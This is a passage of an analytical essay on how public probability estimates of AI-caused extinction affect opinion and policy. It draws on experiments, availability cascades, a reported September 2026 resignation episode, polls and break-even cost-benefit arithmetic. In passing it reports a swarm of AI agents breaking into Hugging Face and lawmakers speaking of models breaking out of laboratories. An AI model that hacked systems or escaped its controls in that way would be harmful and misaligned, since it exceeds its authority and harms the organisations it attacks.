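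Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might fail to engage people. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find fast AI progress unrealistic, and they struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason comes from terror management theory, an account of how people defend themselves against thoughts of death, and the evidence on fear appeals gives it little support. Tannenbaum's team tested three of the theory's predictions on fear appeals, 89 of which mentioned death, and the data supported none of them. Those predictions were narrower than the claim that people reject messages about death. But if people routinely rejected such messages, the most frightening messages should have done worse than moderate ones, and on average they did about equally well.

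The third reason is more plausible, but nuclear war is a possible counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion and policy even though nobody had lived through a nuclear war of that kind. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI extinction may become more effective as people see AI systems cause serious harm. Their test took place almost a year before Hubinger's statement, so the ranking may already be out of date.

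### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Another objection to extinction warnings is that they work too well and distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of writing the same across groups.

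The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

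This is probably the most reliable of the AI studies, because the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. It still addresses only part of the objection. A person can rate two dangers 8 out of 10, but a minister with one free afternoon or a newspaper with one front page has to choose between them. The distraction that critics fear could therefore happen in government or the press even if every reader remained worried about both.

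It is also unclear which belief the headlines changed. The capability question was about how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the answers might not separate how likely an outcome was from how serious it would be, which is the distinction that matters most for probability neglect, so they added separate questions.

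### What the AI studies measured

The four studies of AI messages cover different reactions, and none covers all of them. There may be other studies with better measures.

| Study | Belief | Worry | Support for policy | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | Average estimate up 1.3 points without counterarguments | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Average estimate up 6.4 points | Not measured | Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority up from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
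| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Which messages people found most compelling, but not what they did |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe up by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | Feelings towards AI measured, but no result in the main article | Measured, but no result in the main article | Petition offered, but no result in the main article |

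Warnings can therefore raise people's estimates a little, at least for a few minutes. There is very little evidence that they change anything else. Even the "global priority" question is a weak measure of support for policy, because people can agree with it without committing to a particular law or cost.

### A trial of the number itself

None of these studies changed the stated probability while keeping the rest of the warning the same, which is what a test of probability neglect requires. A limited search found no such trial about AI, though one may exist. The argument from expert opinion comes closest, and people may have taken the 5% it cited into account when they gave their second estimates. But AI Impacts didn't measure what people felt or did after accepting that number.

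A trial would be fairly easy to run. The experimenters would randomly assign participants to six groups. Four would read a short warning in which an AI researcher puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, with a different figure for each group. A fifth would read "a real chance" in place of the number, to show whether a number adds anything, and a sixth would read an unrelated article. The experimenters might not need to invent the estimates, since researchers' answers to surveys have ranged from zero to far above 50%.

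Everyone would then give their own estimate, rate their worry, and name the most their household would pay each year for a safety programme that removed the danger. To measure action with real money, the study would also give them a $2 bonus and let them donate any part of it to a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The table shows how the amount people are willing to pay should change with the stated probability, if they believe it. Each column starts at 1 for a probability of 0.1%. The middle columns use the two probability-weighting formulas from the experiments on money and medicines.

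| Stated probability | Expected loss | Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula | Weights estimated for drug side effects | Complete neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 54 | 2.4 | 1 |

Few people could pay 500 times as much as anyone else, so payments would level off for that reason alone. Also, 0.1% is slightly below the range the side-effect study tested. But the trial should easily distinguish the 1992 formula from complete neglect because their predictions are so far apart, though it would be harder to tell the last two columns apart.

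The main difficulty is that people might not believe the number they are given. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is 10%. She might raise her estimate to 15% after reading that a researcher says 50%, and lower it to 8% after reading 0.1%. Although the stated probabilities differ by a factor of 500, her own estimates differ by less than a factor of two, so she should pay similar amounts in both cases. An experimenter who looked only at the payments would wrongly conclude that she was neglecting probability. The experimenter could detect the problem by asking for her own estimate, or avoid it by asking another group a hypothetical question, such as how much they would pay if they knew the chance was 1%.

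The trial should also include a less frightening outcome with the same four probabilities, such as an AI failure that costs every household $1,000. If payments rose with the probability of losing money but stayed flat for extinction, that would support Sunstein's explanation. If payments stayed flat for both, people might find such probabilities hard to use regardless of emotion.

Worry and donations might also respond differently to the stated probability, as worry and prices did in the study of investors that Sunstein described.

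A finding that the stated probability made no difference would mean little unless the trial was large. If 30% of people donated after reading an estimate of 1% and 35% after reading one of 10%, the experimenters would need nearly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups would require about 8,200 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Adding four groups for the $1,000 loss would bring the total to nearly 14,000.

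## What public doom estimates have done in politics

The American public heard Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" in the same week as a resignation, a dispute in Washington and renewed attention to AI agents that had hacked a company. Unlike in an experiment, nobody controlled who heard what, so we can't isolate the estimate's effect. We can still compare the events of September 2026 with Sunstein's theory of how fear spreads through a population and turns into law.

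### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) describes availability cascades, in which concern spreads because each public mention of a danger makes it seem more likely and prompts further mentions.

A cascade usually begins with a striking event, such as chemicals seeping into a basement. People who judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind now think it more likely, and they talk about it. Neighbours who know little about chemicals adopt what others seem to believe, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Some neighbours have doubts but keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to look callous, which is a reputational cascade. As people voice fewer doubts, they hear mostly about harm, and the danger comes to mind even more easily.

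Some people start or feed cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. They may be campaigners, journalists, companies or officials, and their motives may be selfish or unselfish.

An informational cascade can mislead a group even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose the residents of a street think a chemical is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has private evidence, such as a doctor's opinion, that is right two times out of three. They speak in turn at a meeting. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should say so too, even if her own evidence suggests that the chemical is safe, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have said "dangerous" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her and also says "dangerous", as does everyone after him.

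If the chemical is safe, the street's residents still have a one-in-five chance of settling on "dangerous", assuming that people follow their own evidence when the clues balance. If a hundred residents had voted without hearing one another, the majority would almost certainly have been right. So a hundred people repeating a warning or a doom estimate may add nothing to what the first two knew.

A cascade differs from probability neglect because it distorts people's estimates of the danger, as the availability heuristic does. But the two errors can reinforce each other, since someone who would be equally frightened by a 1% and a 10% risk has little reason to find out which estimate is right.

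### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and playground on the old canal. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears.

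Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived near the Love Canal chemical dump, went from door to door in 1978 to organise protests. The health department gave residents their blood counts without explaining them, and the residents couldn't understand them. That August, New York's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked why their own health mattered less, and the state agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 the press obtained a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed. It reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Scientists later rejected the study, but at the time anyone who urged caution risked being accused of helping with a cover-up.

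Congress passed the Superfund law the same year to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country, at a cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among Love Canal residents. Kuran and Sunstein think campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money.

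Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is a closer parallel to a doom estimate because campaigners put a number on the danger. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from unfinished rodent tests to estimate that about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported this in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Many schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at 1 in 111,000, about 26 times lower, and later at 1 in 250,000, but the manufacturer still stopped selling Alar in the United States.

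Alar's withdrawal despite a much lower risk estimate is not clear evidence of probability neglect. Demand for apples had already collapsed when the EPA announced its first figure. Some parents may never have heard that figure, and others may have trusted the NRDC more. Kuran and Sunstein think the manufacturer gave up Alar to avoid the cost of a legal fight, a motive that doesn't show how anyone weighed the odds of cancer.

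David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the science behind the Alar scare in the *Washington Post* in 1998, as Kuran and Sunstein mention in a footnote. A ban may have been reasonable even on the EPA's final estimate of 1 in 250,000. The NRDC's figure implied 4,700 to 6,200 cancers, so the EPA's implies about 80 to 100. A government might well ban a chemical to prevent 80 cancers if the chemical's benefits are that apples stay on the tree longer and look better. But a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, in which case the ban prevented no cancers.

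Kuran and Sunstein also chose these cases because they thought the reaction went further than the evidence justified. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade. Love Canal and Alar show that a cascade can produce expensive laws based on weak evidence, but they don't show how often this happens.

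### The 2023 statement

The best-known warning about AI before September 2026 contained no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and newspapers around the world reported it. Critics complained that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing, and Hoes and Gilardi later tested this objection.

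The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults about the statement soon afterwards, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed mostly said that other problems mattered more or that AI would not cause extinction.

Leaving out the number made the statement easier to sign, because a scientist who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both call it a global priority. But it also let people agree without committing themselves to anything. A government can't learn from the 59% how likely people thought extinction was, or what they would give up to prevent it.

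### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger also gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade.

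*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people in AI companies were generally more concerned. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the *Hindustan Times* describes how the alarm spread that week. Views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. A pastor in Miami took questions about AI at a Bible study. Two parents at a school hockey game asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had introduced bills on AI oversight, what was going on.

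Other lawmakers responded on 9 September. Of the four quoted in International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, only Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, mentioned a probability. Instead of Hubinger's estimate, he recalled Elon Musk telling him a year earlier that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, talked about researchers resigning and models breaking out of laboratories. Her colleague Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he already supported, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll.

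On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing the AI race to China.

Two days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the United States and China. GZERO Media reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly supported him. Trump rejected the idea and wrote that all AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President". The Chinese government criticised "fearmongering".

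Some of the legislation that newspapers reported alongside the warning was already under way. Sanders had written to the heads of AI companies in August, urging them to pause. He then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. The week Coxon resigned, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on independent organisations that check AI systems against state law, and another creating a register of AI auditors. The state legislature had finished its session on 31 August, so it had passed both bills before Coxon resigned.

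The resignation led three US senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). But the House was in recess until November, so a federal law had little chance of passing quickly.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He announced the accord within a month of dismissing the danger, but no law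 obliges the companies to keep their promises.

### How the estimate changed in the retelling

Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", and the Irish Times asked in a headline what to do if AI had a 10% chance of killing us all by 2030. Both seem to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline.

The difference is large, because a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030 if the risk were spread evenly over the ten years. International Business Times notes that Hubinger also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk and that he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. That puts even less of the danger in the next four years. Someone who read only the headlines could therefore have weighed the stated probability correctly and still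 been more frightened than Hubinger's estimate justified.

### Whether it was a cascade

The week fits part of Kuran and Sunstein's description. A striking event set it off, and people who knew little about AI relied on those who seemed well informed. Each retelling prompted more. For example, a counsellor in Detroit texted Coxon's television interview to her group chats.

But doubters were still speaking openly in September 2026, whereas in a full cascade they fall silent. The president mocked the warning. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The Detroit counsellor said some of her friends thought she was "the weird friend". At a Bay Area event that Thursday, an executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives, and none took the threat to humanity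 seriously.

Coxon thinks social pressure had been working in the other direction. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and admit their fears in private. Kuran and Sunstein's theory covers this case too. If people hide a belief because they think nobody respectable shares it, one public statement can lead many others to admit it. Kuran had used this idea to explain the sudden fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The alarm might then reveal opinions that insiders already held rather than create new ones. The surveys of AI researchers support this to some extent, since many had anonymously given estimates of 10% or more.

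Allies of the Trump administration attributed the warning's spread to availability entrepreneurs. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that an existing network of advocates had spread it. *Follow the Power*, in the partisan newsletter amuse, repeats his case and points out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that several of the first people to share his post worked for AI safety groups. Coxon told the *Journal* that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response.

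Advocates clearly helped spread the post, and a newspaper can't write an exclusive without advance notice. Neither fact shows that the warning was false or that Coxon didn't believe it. Roughly the same people had been spreading similar warnings for years to much smaller audiences, so their efforts alone don't explain why this one succeeded.

Sacks also asked what Coxon had revealed. The newsletter's author answers that Coxon produced no hidden document or incident, only a forecast, and that the press treated the forecast as a disclosure. Coxon largely agrees about the facts. He rejects the whistleblower label and says he was repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

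### What the polls show

Several organisations polled Americans between 13 and 27 September. The results for the first poll in the table come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Those for the other polls come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac's dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

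| Poll | Dates | Adults | Margin of error | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 points | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | 2.5 points | What should happen to AI development | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
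| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 3 points | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 3.5 points | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% "very", 35% "somewhat" |

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. This figure and Quinnipiac's 73% from weeks earlier come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show that fear halved. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be "somewhat concerned" about it and still not call it a high risk.

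Politico's answer options are hard to interpret because they mix likelihood with seriousness. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but a person could call a 1% chance of extinction "significant" because of what is at stake. Party loyalty doesn't explain the 17% who chose "almost certain," since equal shares of Trump and Harris voters chose it, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

The answers a poll offers also affect how radical the public seems. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who want a slowdown probably choose a pause when a poll gives them nothing in between.

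People can tell more probable AI harms from less probable ones, and they don't rate extinction as the most likely just because it is the worst. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as for extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These answers don't test for probability neglect, though, because the pollsters didn't ask what people would sacrifice to prevent each harm.

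Measuring whether opinion changed requires asking the same question before and after the warning. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share saying yes was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest so far. If the August sample was about as large as September's, sampling error alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points about one time in eight. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question mentions extinction, so people's estimates of that risk could have risen sharply without affecting either series.

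Americans were wary of fast AI development well before Coxon resigned. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. The polls' wording differs too much to show whether caution rose or fell. AP-NORC also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so his dismissal of the danger doesn't seem to have persuaded the public.

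### Why nobody can isolate the number's effect

Even a large change in opinion between August and September would not have shown the effect of "more than 10%", because comparing the two months measures the combined effect of several events. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and employees and co-founders of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. Anthropic disclosed that people had used its models in military attacks and surveillance. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate came on the same evening. Amodei's essay followed four days later, a day before the first of the September polls began.

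Harford is unsure why this particular post provoked such a strong reaction, but suggests that its timing, after the Hugging Face attack, was one reason. An executive at a cybersecurity company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the attack and the Anthropic posts had both changed what his customers talked about.

A warning doesn't need a number to get attention. Coxon's own thread, which drew most of the attention, contained no percentage, and neither did the 2023 statement, which became world news. A number from a famous person isn't always enough, either. Musk had given Cruz a higher figure in 2025, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance of things going very badly, but neither statement caused anything like the alarm of September 2026.

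Hubinger's estimate may still have mattered. It gave journalists a short phrase for headlines and turned "could kill us all" into a claim that readers could compare with other risks. Measuring its effect would require showing people the same warning with and without the figure, as in the trial described earlier. A pollster could still do this, but most Americans have now heard the news, so people who aren't shown the figure might remember it anyway.

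### Candour and urgency

Coxon's complaint that insiders soften their language also supports stating risks in numbers. If a researcher believes there is a 10% chance that her work will help kill everyone, the people she puts at risk have a strong claim to know. Telling them only that "there are serious risks" would be true but would mislead them about what she thinks.

This is a good reason not to hide an estimate from people who ask for it. It doesn't make the estimate accurate, and the speaker has to be as candid about its conditions as about the percentage. Hubinger explained that his concern was about future systems, but people repeated that explanation less than the number.

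Others defend strong warnings because time is short. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, argues that a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had briefly won the attention of policymakers, who were still worried about the wrong risks. Its author admits to having a stake in the argument, because the think tank does this kind of work.

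In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, says that fearmongering "gets a bad rap". He asked Eneasz Brodski, another podcaster, whether he would snap his fingers if doing so would give 95% of the world's population a p(doom) of 95%. Brodski said he might not, because he had seen people become convinced of doom and find it harder to live their lives.

Brodski worries about distress, but such a change could also produce bad policy. People who were 95% sure of doom might support drastic measures that would make no sense if the real chance were 5%, or they might give up. Urgency is a reason to seek policymakers' attention, but the 2023 statement got plenty of attention without giving a particular figure.

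### Distraction, failure and hype

Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. Two people can exchange estimates of 10% and 1% without discussing what could go wrong or what anyone should do about it. He also thinks AI companies have distracted the public from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching.

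People kept discussing policy after the exchange in September. Within three weeks of Hubinger's post, politicians and company heads were arguing about outside evaluators, auditors and a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't show that the number started the discussion, since Sanders and the California legislature had begun earlier. Harford's worry about distraction from other dangers is harder to answer, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments covered AI's present harms but not nuclear war or pandemics.

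Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, thinks people who warn of doom fail to persuade the audience that matters most, officials in Washington. Shapira interviewed him before the events of September, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, and Smith said that Shapira and Yudkowsky's record in getting policy passed "is nil". He thinks they talk to officials the way people talk on LessWrong, and that this makes officials less likely to act.

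Events in September weaken part of Smith's criticism. Cruz and Sanders, who agree on little, both called for action after a warning in the style he objects to. But Smith was talking about policy, and the main federal result by early October was an unenforceable accord. His criticism is also more about tone and argument than about danger, since he had just raised his own estimate to about 10%. He had previously put extinction at 0.1% and the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%, thinking mainly of superintelligence. He now worries more that someone will use a less capable AI agent to create a deadly virus.

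Part of Smith's case for 10% shows how weak the support for such a figure can be. He asked several AI models for an estimate, and their first answers were about 1.5%. He kept raising considerations until their answers reached 10%, and by his own account he was trying to make them gloomier. He then treated their answer as support for his. Someone who heard only that an economist and several AI models had all estimated 10% would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

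The last suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. GZERO Media argues that AI companies benefit from making their models seem all-powerful while they prepare to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would also suit them because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. The Los Angeles Times mentions a related theory that the largest companies want regulation to keep out new competitors.

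These motives are plausible for chief executives, but they fit Coxon badly. He told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Hubinger still works there and may own shares, but AI researchers with no stake in Anthropic have given similar estimates in surveys. A company can also profit from a true warning. Most of the public seems to distinguish motive from sincerity. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere and 26% called it marketing, while Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.

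GZERO Media advises people with high doom estimates to warn about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead of the apocalypse. That would probably persuade more people, since far more Americans see a high risk of hacking than of extinction, and listeners could check such warnings against events. But a researcher who thinks extinction is the greatest danger would leave out her main reason for concern. The dangers may also require different precautions. Better computer security would limit the damage from criminals who use AI, but it might do little against a system much more capable than the people defending the network.

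## How policy can use a disputed probability

A government considering a rule for AI companies needs to know whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is high enough to justify the rule, but it doesn't need the exact figure. People whose estimates differ tenfold may still agree on whether the probability is high enough.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and its probability is p if the government does nothing. The expected loss is pL. A precaution that removes a share r of the risk cuts the probability to p(1 − r), which reduces the expected loss by prL. If the precaution costs C, it is worth taking when prL is greater than C, or

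p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of harm at which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose a worldwide programme of AI regulation would cost $1 trillion and remove 10% of the risk of extinction. If the loss from extinction is $10,000 trillion, or $1.25 million for each of the eight billion people alive, then rL is $1,000 trillion and the break-even probability is 0.1%. These figures are illustrative.

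Estimates of 2% and 17% are both far above 0.1%, so both call for starting the programme. Estimates of 0.01% and 1 in 15 million are both below 0.1%, so both call for rejecting the programme. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could disagree about whether the risk from AI was 3% or 0.38% without affecting this decision.

For policy, a rough number is more useful than a comparison. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, the AI scientist who founded AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That could mean a probability above or below 0.1%.

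The break-even probability depends heavily on r and L. The table keeps the cost at $1 trillion.

| Loss from extinction | Programme removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $10,000 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $100,000 trillion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

Public debate is mostly about p, the probability of catastrophe, but r, the share of that risk a policy would remove, matters just as much. It is probably as hard to estimate, because no one has observed a regulation preventing an AI catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 1%, but one thinks the programme would remove 10% of it and the other thinks 0.1%. The first person's break-even probability is 0.1% and the second's is 10%, so the first will support the programme and the second will oppose it.

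The estimate also has to be the probability of doom without the precaution. A reader of Hanania's article on doom estimates pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a $1 trillion programme would remove 90% of the risk, which gives a break-even probability of about 0.011%. If a forecaster gives an estimate of 0.01% because she assumes governments will adopt the programme, her estimate without it is 0.1%, about nine times the break-even figure. Comparing her 0.01% with the break-even figure would wrongly rule the programme out.

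### Telling sound reasoning from neglect

Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for very similar policies. For the $1 trillion programme, that is correct. A person who supports the same law at both probabilities may have done the arithmetic, so her view isn't necessarily a sign of probability neglect.

Moving the estimate across the break-even point can show whether she is neglecting the probability. If she would still support the programme at 1 in 15 million, with the same cost and benefits, she probably is. Changing the cost is another test. At $50 trillion the break-even probability is 5%, so she should oppose the programme if she believes the probability is 2% and support it if she believes it is 17%.

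A third way is to ask how much she would pay at most. That amount should change whenever the probability does, even if her decision about a particular price stays the same.

| Estimated risk | Most that removing 10% of it is worth | Worth $1 trillion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | $170 trillion | Yes |
| 2% | $20 trillion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | Only just |
| 0.01% | $100 billion | No |
| 1 in 15 million | $67 million | No |

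This is why the break-even argument doesn't justify the answers in the shock and arsenic experiments, where people stated the most they would pay. But someone answering the September 2026 polls could sensibly have wanted to slow AI development whether the probability was 2% or 17%.

The reader's claim fails for more drastic measures. Suppose a long halt in AI development cost $500 trillion, roughly four years of the world's economic output, and removed half of the risk. The break-even probability would be 10%, so the halt would be worth its cost if the probability were 17% but not if it were 2%.

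### Risks that precautions create

Precautions can cause harm. In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked radioactive coolant. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that the public reaction ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They think the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health.

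AI regulation could backfire in a similar way, for instance if it slowed careful companies and let a careless one take the lead. Suppose a precaution removes a share r of the original risk but adds a probability q of an equally bad catastrophe. It is then worth taking only if

p > C / (rL) + q / r.

In the $1 trillion example, an added risk of 0.1% raises the break-even probability from 0.1% to 1.1%. The programme would still be justified at the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, but not at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

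The calculation should also include lost benefits. If the programme delayed new medicines and other advances worth $5 trillion, its full cost would be $6 trillion and the break-even probability 0.6%, which also falls between the two groups' estimates. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses AI among other hazards, lists three problems with trying to eliminate a worst case: the attempt can impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or potential "miracles", and create new dangers whose probability is also unknown.

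In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest form of the principle, under which regulators restrict an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids both regulation and inaction when both might cause harm.

### When nobody knows the probability

If a doom estimate is only a "gut feeling", as Hinton told CNN, officials may feel they have no p to compare with the break-even probability.

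One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two choices. The first either gives you $100 or gets you shot, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems wise to take the second. If you learned that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might take the first instead.

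The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Many students seemed to follow it when they chose between drugs, although they knew the exact probabilities. A government that uses this rule responds the same way to a 50% risk and a 1-in-30-million risk, and the only good defence for doing so is that it can't tell which of them it faces.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a limited version of the precautionary principle, which calls for precautions against the worst case when the possible harm is catastrophic. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some probabilities are unknown. The first two are reasons to do the cost-benefit calculation properly, and only the third is a reason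 to do without it. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he also accepted that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster makes sense.

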